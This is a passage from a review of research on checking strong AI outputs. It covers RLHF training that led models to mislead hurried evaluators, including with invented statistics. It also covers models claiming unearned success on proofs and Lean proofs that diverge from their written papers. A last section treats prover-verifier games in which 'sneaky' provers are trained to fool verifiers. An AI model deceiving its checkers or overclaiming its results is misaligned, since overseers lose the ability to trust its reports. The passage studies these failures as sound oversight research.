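The evaluators put in at least as much effort on the later outputs. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the later arguments had fewer contradictions and more plausible evidence, some of it invented. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the programmers gave up reading them and relied on tests. One program passed every test the evaluator thought of but failed almost three-quarters of the benchmark's tests.

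Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models only for correctness. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. But in the reading task the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure", which the study counted as a rejection. This fits outcome-based training, which rewards neither misleading readers nor explaining well.

### The dispute over the 2024 result

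Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code. In the main reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they argue that major bugs may account for much of the result.

The most serious problems affect the reading task. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the cut version. The reward models weren't given any of the passage. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognized it, so training could improve only how the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the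 time.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly moved from chance, so the missing text was the main reason the original model never became more accurate.

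Wen and colleagues argued that the missing information was realistic because human judges often can't check a long source either. They also said that judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other information to use. Their objection seems right for the reading task. A reward model without the passage can't reward correctness at all, whereas a hurried person with the passage, which Wen's evaluators had, will catch some errors and so reward correctness a little.

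Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the full programming experiment, so their reply does not overturn those parts. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be surprised if this explained most of the effect. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

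The cause matters less for the question of what people can judge, because the evaluators read those arguments and approved 65–70% of the wrong ones. The reading task is therefore fairly good evidence that people in a hurry struggle to detect unsupported arguments, even though it is poor evidence about what RLHF normally does to a model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result from a separate RLHF experiment. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common in a test about selling products.

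### Giving the reader something to check

More persuasive explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI system. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people made 6,400 decisions about census and student data with the help of an AI system's predictions. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw explanations written to be more or less persuasive. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on how often people were right. They followed the system somewhat more when its explanation was mildly persuasive, though the evidence for this was weak, and the effect tapered off when the persuasion became extreme.

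Explanations that quote evidence may be safer than ones that only summarize a conclusion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested this in fact-checking, where earlier studies had found that fluent summaries could persuade people to accept wrong verdicts. Its explanations picked out the relevant parts of the evidence and described how those parts affected the system's verdict or its confidence. People who read them followed wrong advice no more often than people who got no explanation. The researchers suggest that seeing the evidence lets readers notice when something is out of context. However, they tested explanations from only one type of model, and they warn that stronger models may be better at misleading people.

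Wen's evaluators also had evidence to look at, but it often misled them. One likely difference is that they could check less of it, since three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage carefully. Kirchner's contractors had only 45 seconds, but they were checking grade-school mathematics, where the evidence is a few lines of arithmetic. The false trust study points to another remedy, which is to present the case both for and against the answer. That format had the lowest false trust of those in the study, and it gives readers a reason to doubt the answer that they might not have thought of themselves.

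Nobody has yet measured understanding, perceived clarity and correct judgment in the same people reading the same explanations, so it is unclear how closely the three are related. The studies by Shi, Bhambri and Wen show that it is risky to infer one from another. A model's score doesn't determine how much its users will learn, a high clarity rating doesn't show that the rater could find a mistake, and approval can rise while judgment gets worse. An experiment on whether people can catch a strong solver's errors has to include errors and give people a realistic amount of time to find them.

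## Checking the proofs of models that solve hard mathematics

Researchers who grade mathematical proofs run something close to that experiment, with expert readers who expect errors and look for them. Mathematics also separates solving from explaining unusually well, because many tests check only the final answer, whereas a proof has to convince a reader at every step.

A classic puzzle shows how a false argument can lead to a correct answer. The puzzle is to count the regions formed inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points on it and no three lines cross at the same place. One, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions. Someone who assumes that the number keeps doubling will correctly answer 16 for five points, but will answer 32 for six, when the true number is 31. A test with only the five-point question would give this false argument full marks, and outcome-based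 reinforcement learning would reward it in full.

### Right answers and invalid proofs

In 2025, the best models did about as well as top human contestants in competitions with numerical answers. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven of these models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest that requires proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts graded the attempts, with two experts scoring each attempt out of 7 points.

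The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average total, 12.6 out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, and none of the other seven scored above 2.0. Of the top four, only Gemini was available before the problems became public, so the others may have had an advantage.

Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The only notable exceptions were two attempts by o3. The most common errors were unjustified or false steps in the logic. Some models called a crucial step trivial, or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held. Petrov and colleagues also saw signs of training based on final answers. In one problem, QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers met the condition, then gave only 2 as its boxed final answer.

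These scores don't show how much of the models' difficulty was in explaining. Many attempts failed because the whole approach was wrong, and a model that never found a proof had nothing valid to explain. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, comes closer to separating finding a proof from explaining it. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs by six models, and 13 judges with olympiad experience marked each as correct or incorrect. For one set of 112 problems with definite final answers, the researchers kept only solutions that ended in the right answer and then had the proofs judged.

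On these problems, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right answer about equally often. When the researchers also required a valid proof, Gemini lost only 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. Two models can therefore look equally good at mathematics on an answer-only test and differ greatly in whether a reader can rely on their arguments. (A right answer with an invalid proof could still come from a model that had a valid argument and wrote it down badly, but it could equally come from a lucky pattern.)

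### How well the graders do

The judges were not infallible either. Two of them independently graded about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each judge errs with probability p, and the errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

This gives p ≈ 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Both judges are likely to miss a subtle error more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, so the true rate may be higher. Most of these problems were at high-school level, and the judges often had a reference solution.

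Models were much worse graders in the first study. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini the marking scheme and a correct solution for each problem, and it awarded its own attempts an average of 19.5 points where the experts gave 0.9. It overrated QwQ's solutions the most, giving them 23.8 points against the experts' 1.2. The researchers suspect this is because QwQ's solutions were simpler and so easier for the grader to interpret. If so, clear writing made a weak grader more likely to accept wrong proofs, much as it did with some of the people in Wen's experiments.

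Stronger models have largely closed this gap on competition problems. In the later study, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs, about as often as two people agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 scored below 64%, which a grader would have scored by rejecting every proof, since 36% were correct. Four models graded both their own proofs and others', and three of them were less accurate on their own proofs. This matters for a model working alone on an unsolved problem, because it has to decide when its proof is finished.

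### Training a model to find its own errors

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek tried to train this ability directly. They point out that a reward for correct final answers cannot be applied to theorems that have no numerical answer, so they trained a verifier to assess proofs and a prover to write proofs the verifier would accept.

The verifier's training began with model-written proofs of competition problems that experts had scored. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier had to list the problems in each proof and give its own score s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert score.

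A verifier can earn this reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while citing errors that aren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms too, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. Since the ratings came from the meta-verifier, some of the gain could reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than making better criticisms.

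The prover had to write a proof, then criticize it and score it as the verifier would. If the output is in the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-criticism. The following cases are invented.

| Proof | Verifier's score (s) | Prover's own score (s′) | Rating of self-criticism (m) | Reward |
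|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, and the prover says so | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gap, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Minor gap, presented as complete | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Fatal flaw, admitted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, presented as complete | 0 | 1 | any | 0 |

The models in the olympiad study lost nothing by claiming success, but here a prover that makes a false claim loses part of its reward if the verifier notices the flaw. Suppose the prover knows of a fatal flaw, and the verifier misses it with probability q. The proof earns the same on average whatever the prover says about it, so only the second term of the reward matters. If a self-criticism that agrees with the verifier gets full marks, claiming the proof is correct earns the 0.24 with probability q, and admitting the flaw earns it with probability 1 − q. Admitting the flaw therefore earns more on average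 only if the verifier catches such flaws more than half the time.

A better prover will make subtler errors, so the verifier has to keep improving. Experts could not label enough difficult proofs, so Shao and colleagues largely automated the work. The verifier wrote many separate criticisms of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked them. A proof received the score given by its harshest criticisms if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of them, and a score of 1 if it confirmed no criticism at all. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

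In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labeling, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But it labels a flawed proof as correct if no criticism identifies the flaw, so it could reinforce any error that the verifier consistently misses.

For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 separate checks. Human experts then graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem fully, it typically identified the real faults in its proof.

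Training on proof quality improved both the proofs and the model's account of their weaknesses. The benefit to readers is less clear. The scoring rules require complete, clearly justified steps, which should help anyone checking the argument. But the verifier and the prover came from the same model, so they were about equally capable. Shao and colleagues didn't test whether a less capable reader could follow the proofs or find their errors.

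### Olympiad proofs in 2026

A year after the first olympiad study, some models were scoring far above 30%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a May report on the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A jury of language models graded the proofs, and the researchers then reviewed every proof by hand. Other strong models scored much lower on the same contest, with Enterprise DNA (2026) listing earlier MathArena scores of 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6.

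The software company Cline reports that GPT-5.6 Sol earned a perfect score on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Other models graded that test, so the result is weaker evidence, though Cline says other groups have reproduced it.

Writing a valid proof for a high-school olympiad problem is therefore no longer a clear weakness of the best models, but claiming too much still is. MathArena also asks models to prove false statements based on recent research papers, and *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that models frequently claim to succeed. Olympiad problems rarely expose this habit because the statements that contestants have to prove are true, whereas in research nobody knows in advance whether a statement is true.

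### Seven hundred manuscripts from OpenAI

According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, which is the best-known test of research-level mathematics. But FrontierMath grades final answers, as Petrov and colleagues point out, so this score has the same limitation as the numerical contests of 2025. Proofs at this level need specialists to grade them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its attempts at ten research problems was hard to establish without expert review.

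On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

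OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while another Infobae article credits outside experts.

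Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because almost nobody had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with number theory, his field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

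Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help readers decide how far to trust an unverified proof. Suppose the model produces a convincing false proof for 2% of the problems it tries (an invented figure). With 4,000 problems, that would be 80 false results, a large share of 372 groups unless someone had filtered them out. A record of how often the model wrongly reported success would show how serious this risk is.

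Mathematicians disagree about the quality of the writing, and many of the published comments are harsh. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the papers he looked at, saying they cited other authors better.

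The blog post *Slopocalypse* complains that OpenAI did not even organize the manuscripts usefully, and suggests that it could have worked on readable write-ups if it had tried fewer problems. These are first impressions of only a few papers. The complaints also mix the organization of the collection with the clarity of individual proofs, and some texts may be hard to read because the mathematics is hard.

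In Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says a human would receive the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, for the claimed advance on the Riemann hypothesis. The same release appears to contain both some of the strongest problem-solving yet and texts that experts in the field could not follow.

An earlier release suggests that the readability of such papers depends partly on how much work people put into them. In August, OpenAI published ten results as *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared those manuscripts together with the model, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Even so, experts who read the paper closely told Scientific American about a problem that checking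 the logic would not have revealed. Two of the most exciting results, they said, used existing ideas without properly citing them.

### What a Lean proof settles

To check a result in Lean, someone writes the theorem in Lean's language and supplies a proof, which the computer tests step by step. If the proof compiles with no added assumptions and no placeholders for skipped steps, the formal theorem follows from Lean's rules. Confident prose and long arguments don't make the checker less reliable. It is very close to a sound verifier, meaning one that no prover can get to accept a wrong solution. A proof doesn't have to be clear to pass, so it can be completely checkable even if nobody understands it.

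Until recently, models could rarely write formal proofs. In the 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost 83% of a set of undergraduate contest problems in ordinary mathematical English, while the best model for formal proofs solved under 19% of the benchmark those problems came from. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* found that models still could not use Lean reliably for difficult research problems. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and formalizing and verifying the proof took another 17 hours.

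Someone still has to check that the formal theorem means what the authors claim. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negative values, and subtraction stops at zero, so "2 − 5 = 0" is a theorem about them. A reader who took the minus sign as ordinary subtraction would think the theorem was false. In research mathematics, a theorem's meaning can depend on a long chain of definitions, and an error in any of them could make the theorem easier to prove than the original problem. The reader can skip the proof but has to understand the statement and every definition it depends on.

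The written paper also needs a separate check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a proof with the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. At x = 0, those factors give −1, while the polynomial equals 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof compiled even though the written argument it was supposed to check was wrong.

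Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof too. One lemma concerns an operation N⁻¹, which recovers a function from its rate of change F in a fixed direction. The paper and the closest Lean theorem bound the size of the result and its first m derivatives by different quantities:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ up to order m ≤ C × ‖F‖ up to order m + 4
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ up to order m ≤ K × ‖F‖ up to order m + 5

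The Lean version needs control of one more derivative of F, so it is weaker and does not prove the paper's claim. The paper's short argument for the stronger bound seems to hold. It breaks F into waves of different frequencies k and ends with a sum of terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a different sum and loses a derivative. The mismatch is therefore probably not an error in the paper, but a reader has to check the paper's argument to find that out. In a second case, a bound involving the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof reaches a different inequality from the paper's by a different method.

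Bastounis and colleagues used Astra to look for discrepancies and told it in the prompts that they suspected some. That could have encouraged false alarms, but they also compared the passages by hand. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

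Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches between a paper and its Lean proof to how the model writes the proof. It keeps revising the code until it compiles, and nothing in that process checks whether the reasoning still matches the paper. Outcome-based training has a similar gap, because it rewards a correct final answer regardless of the accompanying text. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could faithfully translate every possible mathematical text. People can still compare one paper with one Lean proof, but the team found that work delicate and very slow.

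The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, once they trust the statement. But it doesn't guarantee the stronger bound for a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma. Readers of the manuscripts without a Lean proof are worse off, because they have only the written argument to check. Hindustan Times reports complaints that AI companies have published papers people can barely understand, and Buzzard's view that the companies are doing only one part of the job.

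Outsiders cannot check at least one such proof. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory used in particle physics has a firm mathematical foundation. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it. The physicists say they want to be convinced that the proof is correct before they release it.

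## Training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check

DeepSeek's prover learned to satisfy a verifier about as capable as itself, but most people who read a strong model's work are less capable than the model. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training could make a strong model's solutions easy for a much weaker model to check, and whether this would also make them easier for people to check. The experiment used grade-school mathematics and models that are now old, but it still matters because it was the first to measure the legibility tax.

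### What correctness-only training did to readers

Kirchner and colleagues started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned the format of mathematical solutions from human-written derivations. They gave it word problems, such as finding the age of Shawna's father if he is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. They trained the baseline with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for reaching the right number, which is 45 in this example.

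The model became much more accurate, and its solutions grew longer. After about 8,000 training steps, the solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply. Contractors judged solutions from the starting model and from the model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. They had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

The contractors could reliably tell whether the starting model's solutions were correct, but they were slower and less accurate at checking the trained model's. OpenAI's general-audience summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions. Their accuracy fell most on questions that the model could not reliably solve, where a reader has the most mistakes to catch.

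The way the study counted errors may explain part of the decline. The study told contractors to judge the whole solution but seems to have counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right. A contractor who rejected an unintelligible solution with the right final answer would therefore have made an error. This would affect the late solutions most, since they were largely unintelligible. The result shows that the text had become a poor guide to whether the answer was right, but not necessarily that contractors judged the reasoning badly.

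### The game behind the method

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues adapted a method from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In the original game, a verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while a more powerful prover tries to get it to answer "yes" whether or not that is correct.

In one example from Anil and colleagues, a verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends a pair of coordinates, and the verifier learns to look there. If the image has a plus sign, the prover does best by pointing to it. If not, the prover can only point to the patch that looks most like one, and the verifier rejects it. The verifier therefore gets useful help even though it has no reason to trust the prover. They found that verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were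 easy to deceive.

The game works only if the players commit to their strategies in the right order. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions and found several ways for it to fail:

- If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can in theory choose "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever happens to be right, and learn nothing about checking.
- If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing.
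- If both commit at once, they can get stuck. The verifier ignores the messages because they are useless, and the prover has no reason to improve messages that the verifier ignores.

These failures disappear when the verifier commits to a rule first and sees the question only afterward. The verifier then needs a rule that works even against a prover that knows it and looks for its weaknesses. Game theorists call a stable outcome of such a game a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues tested their method only on small artificial tasks.

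### A theorem about perfect players

A word problem has many possible answers, so a prover that always argues for "yes" makes no sense. Kirchner and colleagues instead gave the prover two roles. In the helpful role it should write convincing correct solutions, and in the sneaky role convincing incorrect ones. The verifier gives each solution z to problem x a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1, and its loss averages its mistakes over the two roles:

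L = ½ × E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ × E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

Here h(x) and s(x) are the helpful and sneaky solutions, c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and E is the average over problems. The function ℓ is zero only when the verifier's score equals c.

The prover's reward r(v, q) depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution suits the role. The value of q is 1 for a correct solution in the helpful role or an incorrect one in the sneaky role, and 0 otherwise. The theorem requires two things of this reward:

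- Any solution that suits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't, so r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores.
- Among solutions that suit the role, a higher score earns more.

Under Theorem 1, if a prover can be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, then a verifier and a helpful prover are part of a verifier-leading equilibrium of this game exactly when they satisfy completeness (every solution from the helpful prover is correct, and the verifier accepts it) and soundness (the verifier rejects every incorrect solution).

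One direction of the proof shows that if both properties hold, the players are in equilibrium, because none of them can gain by changing strategy. The helpful prover already earns the maximum, r(1, 1). The sneaky prover earns r(0, 1), because every incorrect solution scores 0, and it would earn even less with a correct solution. The verifier's loss is already zero.

For the other direction, suppose the players are at an equilibrium, where the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier scored one of the helpful prover's correct solutions below 1, the loss would be positive. If any incorrect solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover would use it or a more convincing one, which would make the loss positive. Each case contradicts the assumption of equilibrium, so both properties must hold.

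Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real models break several of the theorem's assumptions and that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. A language model samples its solutions from a distribution, and it can represent only some of the possible rules.

The proof also assumes that some verifier can reach a loss of zero, which a small model may be unable to do on hard problems. But a verifier that can solve every problem alone can look at the final number and ignore the rest. Completeness and soundness would then hold even if the prover wrote gibberish followed by "45". The theorem therefore guarantees that the verifier can judge the solution, but not that the explanation helps it do so. A weaker verifier relies more on the explanation because it can't solve every problem alone.

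### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues enlarged the set of problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and split it in half, so the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem. They then repeated the following steps for several rounds:

1. They collected solutions from the starting prover and, after the first round, from the provers of all earlier rounds. Each prover contributed equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
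2. They trained a verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones to the same problem. In practice, its scores could be any number, positive or negative.
3. They trained a prover by reinforcement learning and assigned it the helpful or sneaky role at random for each attempt. In the sneaky role, the prompt asked for a subtle flaw that would change the answer, supposedly as a study aid.
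4. In the main experiment, they ended the round when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those solutions then became training examples for the next verifier.

Both models started each round from their original parameters. Only the collection of examples changed between rounds, so any improvement in the verifier had to come from training on newer tricks.

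The labels came entirely from final answers, so the training never used human judgments of clarity or checked individual steps. Clear writing could emerge only if it helped the verifier predict which answers were right.

### A reward that can punish correct solutions

The most successful reward, which Kirchner and colleagues call signed relative convincingness, compares several solutions to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average verifier score from each solution's score to get V′. The reward is then

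- V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution suits the role
- −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or below, whether or not the solution suits the role

The following example uses four invented solutions whose scores average zero.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 | −2 |
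| Incorrect | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the unconvincing correct solution earns −1, the same as the two incorrect ones. It can even earn less than an incorrect solution. If the second solution, which is incorrect, had scored 0.5 above average instead of 1, it would have earned −0.5. This breaks the theorem's first requirement, that a solution that suits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't.

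The penalty may be one source of the legibility tax. If the prover finds an unusual method that works, but the verifier gives a higher score to a familiar method that produces the wrong answer, training discourages the method that works. Comparing solutions only within each problem limits the damage, because some solutions to a hard problem score above its average even when all of them score low. Training discourages a correct solution only when the verifier gives other solutions to the same problem higher scores.

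Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that does meet the requirement. A solution that suits the role gets its verifier score, and any other solution gets −2. In the helpful role, the four solutions in the table would get 2, −2, −1 and −2, so the unconvincing correct solution now gets a higher reward than the incorrect ones.

This version trained less well. The sneaky prover quickly began to give wrong answers but took longer to make them convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of the error. They trained a very small classifier to guess which role had produced a solution. With this reward, the classifier could easily tell the roles apart throughout training. With the preferred reward, it was nearly perfect by the end of the first round but close to guessing in the last. The verifier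 apparently needs honest and dishonest solutions to look alike if it is to learn to detect errors.

They may not have tuned the alternative reward well, and they did not run the human test with it, so it is unknown whether a reward that did not penalize correct but unconvincing solutions could have reduced the tax without making the text harder to judge.

### How the players changed

OpenAI's summary includes sneaky solutions from two rounds to the problem about Shawna's father. In the first round, the prover set up the problem correctly but wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In the third, its multiplication was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times and got 75. A reader could catch the first error by checking the arithmetic, but would have to compare the solution with the question to catch the second.

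Kirchner and colleagues measured this change by having GPT-4 rate the validity of small parts of each sneaky solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, because the sneaky prover was writing mostly sound solutions with one flaw.

The verifier also became harder to fool, with the sneaky prover needing more training steps each round to find convincing incorrect solutions. But the helpful and sneaky roles shared one set of parameters, so the helpful role might have limited the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers that were always sneaky to attack the verifiers, using three different rewards. These provers also took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds.

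Larger verifiers resisted attacks better. When the verifier had used a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When it had used a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their attacks were far from complete and nobody has a simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover. They also did not try common attacks from research on adversarial robustness, some of which use the verifier's parameters directly.

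In another test, the verifier scored equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the helpful prover. The solution it scored highest was correct more often in later rounds. This shows that the verifier had become better at judging the helpful prover's work, and that the improvement did not come only from the prover making fewer mistakes.

### How large the gap can be

The size of the verifier relative to the prover turned out to matter at the extremes.

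| Verifier's pretraining compute compared with the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| From one thousandth to about one sixtieth | Similar training behavior throughout, with the verifier becoming more robust |
| Equal | Accurate provers, but poor legibility and no growing robustness in the verifier |

With the smallest verifier, the prover learned to fill its solutions with empty phrases. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, it repeatedly wrote that it would define useful concepts and notations, then switched to money and concluded that someone paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a small model may be unable to check the solutions. If so, the prover can raise its score only through features unrelated to correctness.

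They suggest that when the verifier is as large as the prover, a sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes because the two models are so similar. Another possible reason, based on the theorem, is that a verifier able to solve the problems needs the explanation less, so training puts less pressure on the prover to write a clear one.

Neither explanation has direct support. The researchers tuned the mix of training examples for the verifier with one thousandth of the prover's compute and used the same mix for the others, so the very small and very large verifiers might have worked with better settings. If the pattern holds, though, developers would have to replace the verifier as provers improve, because one that worked well for one prover would eventually be too weak for its successors.

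### What the human judges saw

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model, the correctness-only model and helpful provers from different rounds. They judged the helpful provers' solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. They judged the last round's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the last helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

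The verifier's influence on the prover therefore also benefited people, which surprised Kirchner and colleagues. The prover became more accurate without the loss of legibility that came with correctness-only training, though its final solutions were no easier to judge than those it wrote at the start.

Contractors in this study saw no sneaky solutions, so the incorrect solutions they judged were the models' ordinary mistakes. The claim that sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge comes from an earlier pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. In the pilot, ten contractors had up to one minute to judge each solution, and they worked from the earliest round to the latest over about a month. Their accuracy fell, but fatigue could have caused that. Practice would have raised their accuracy over time, hiding some of any real decline.

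The larger study leaves a gap in the human evidence because it tested people only on errors that nobody had designed to fool them, whereas soundness concerns what happens when a prover tries to deceive. If the pilot's result is real, the method makes honest solutions easier for people to judge and dishonest ones harder. A developer would release only the helpful prover, so readers would benefit as long as it stayed helpful.

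The same pilot included an experiment without roles. The prover's reward was the verifier's score, whether its answer was right or wrong, much as in training on human approval. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

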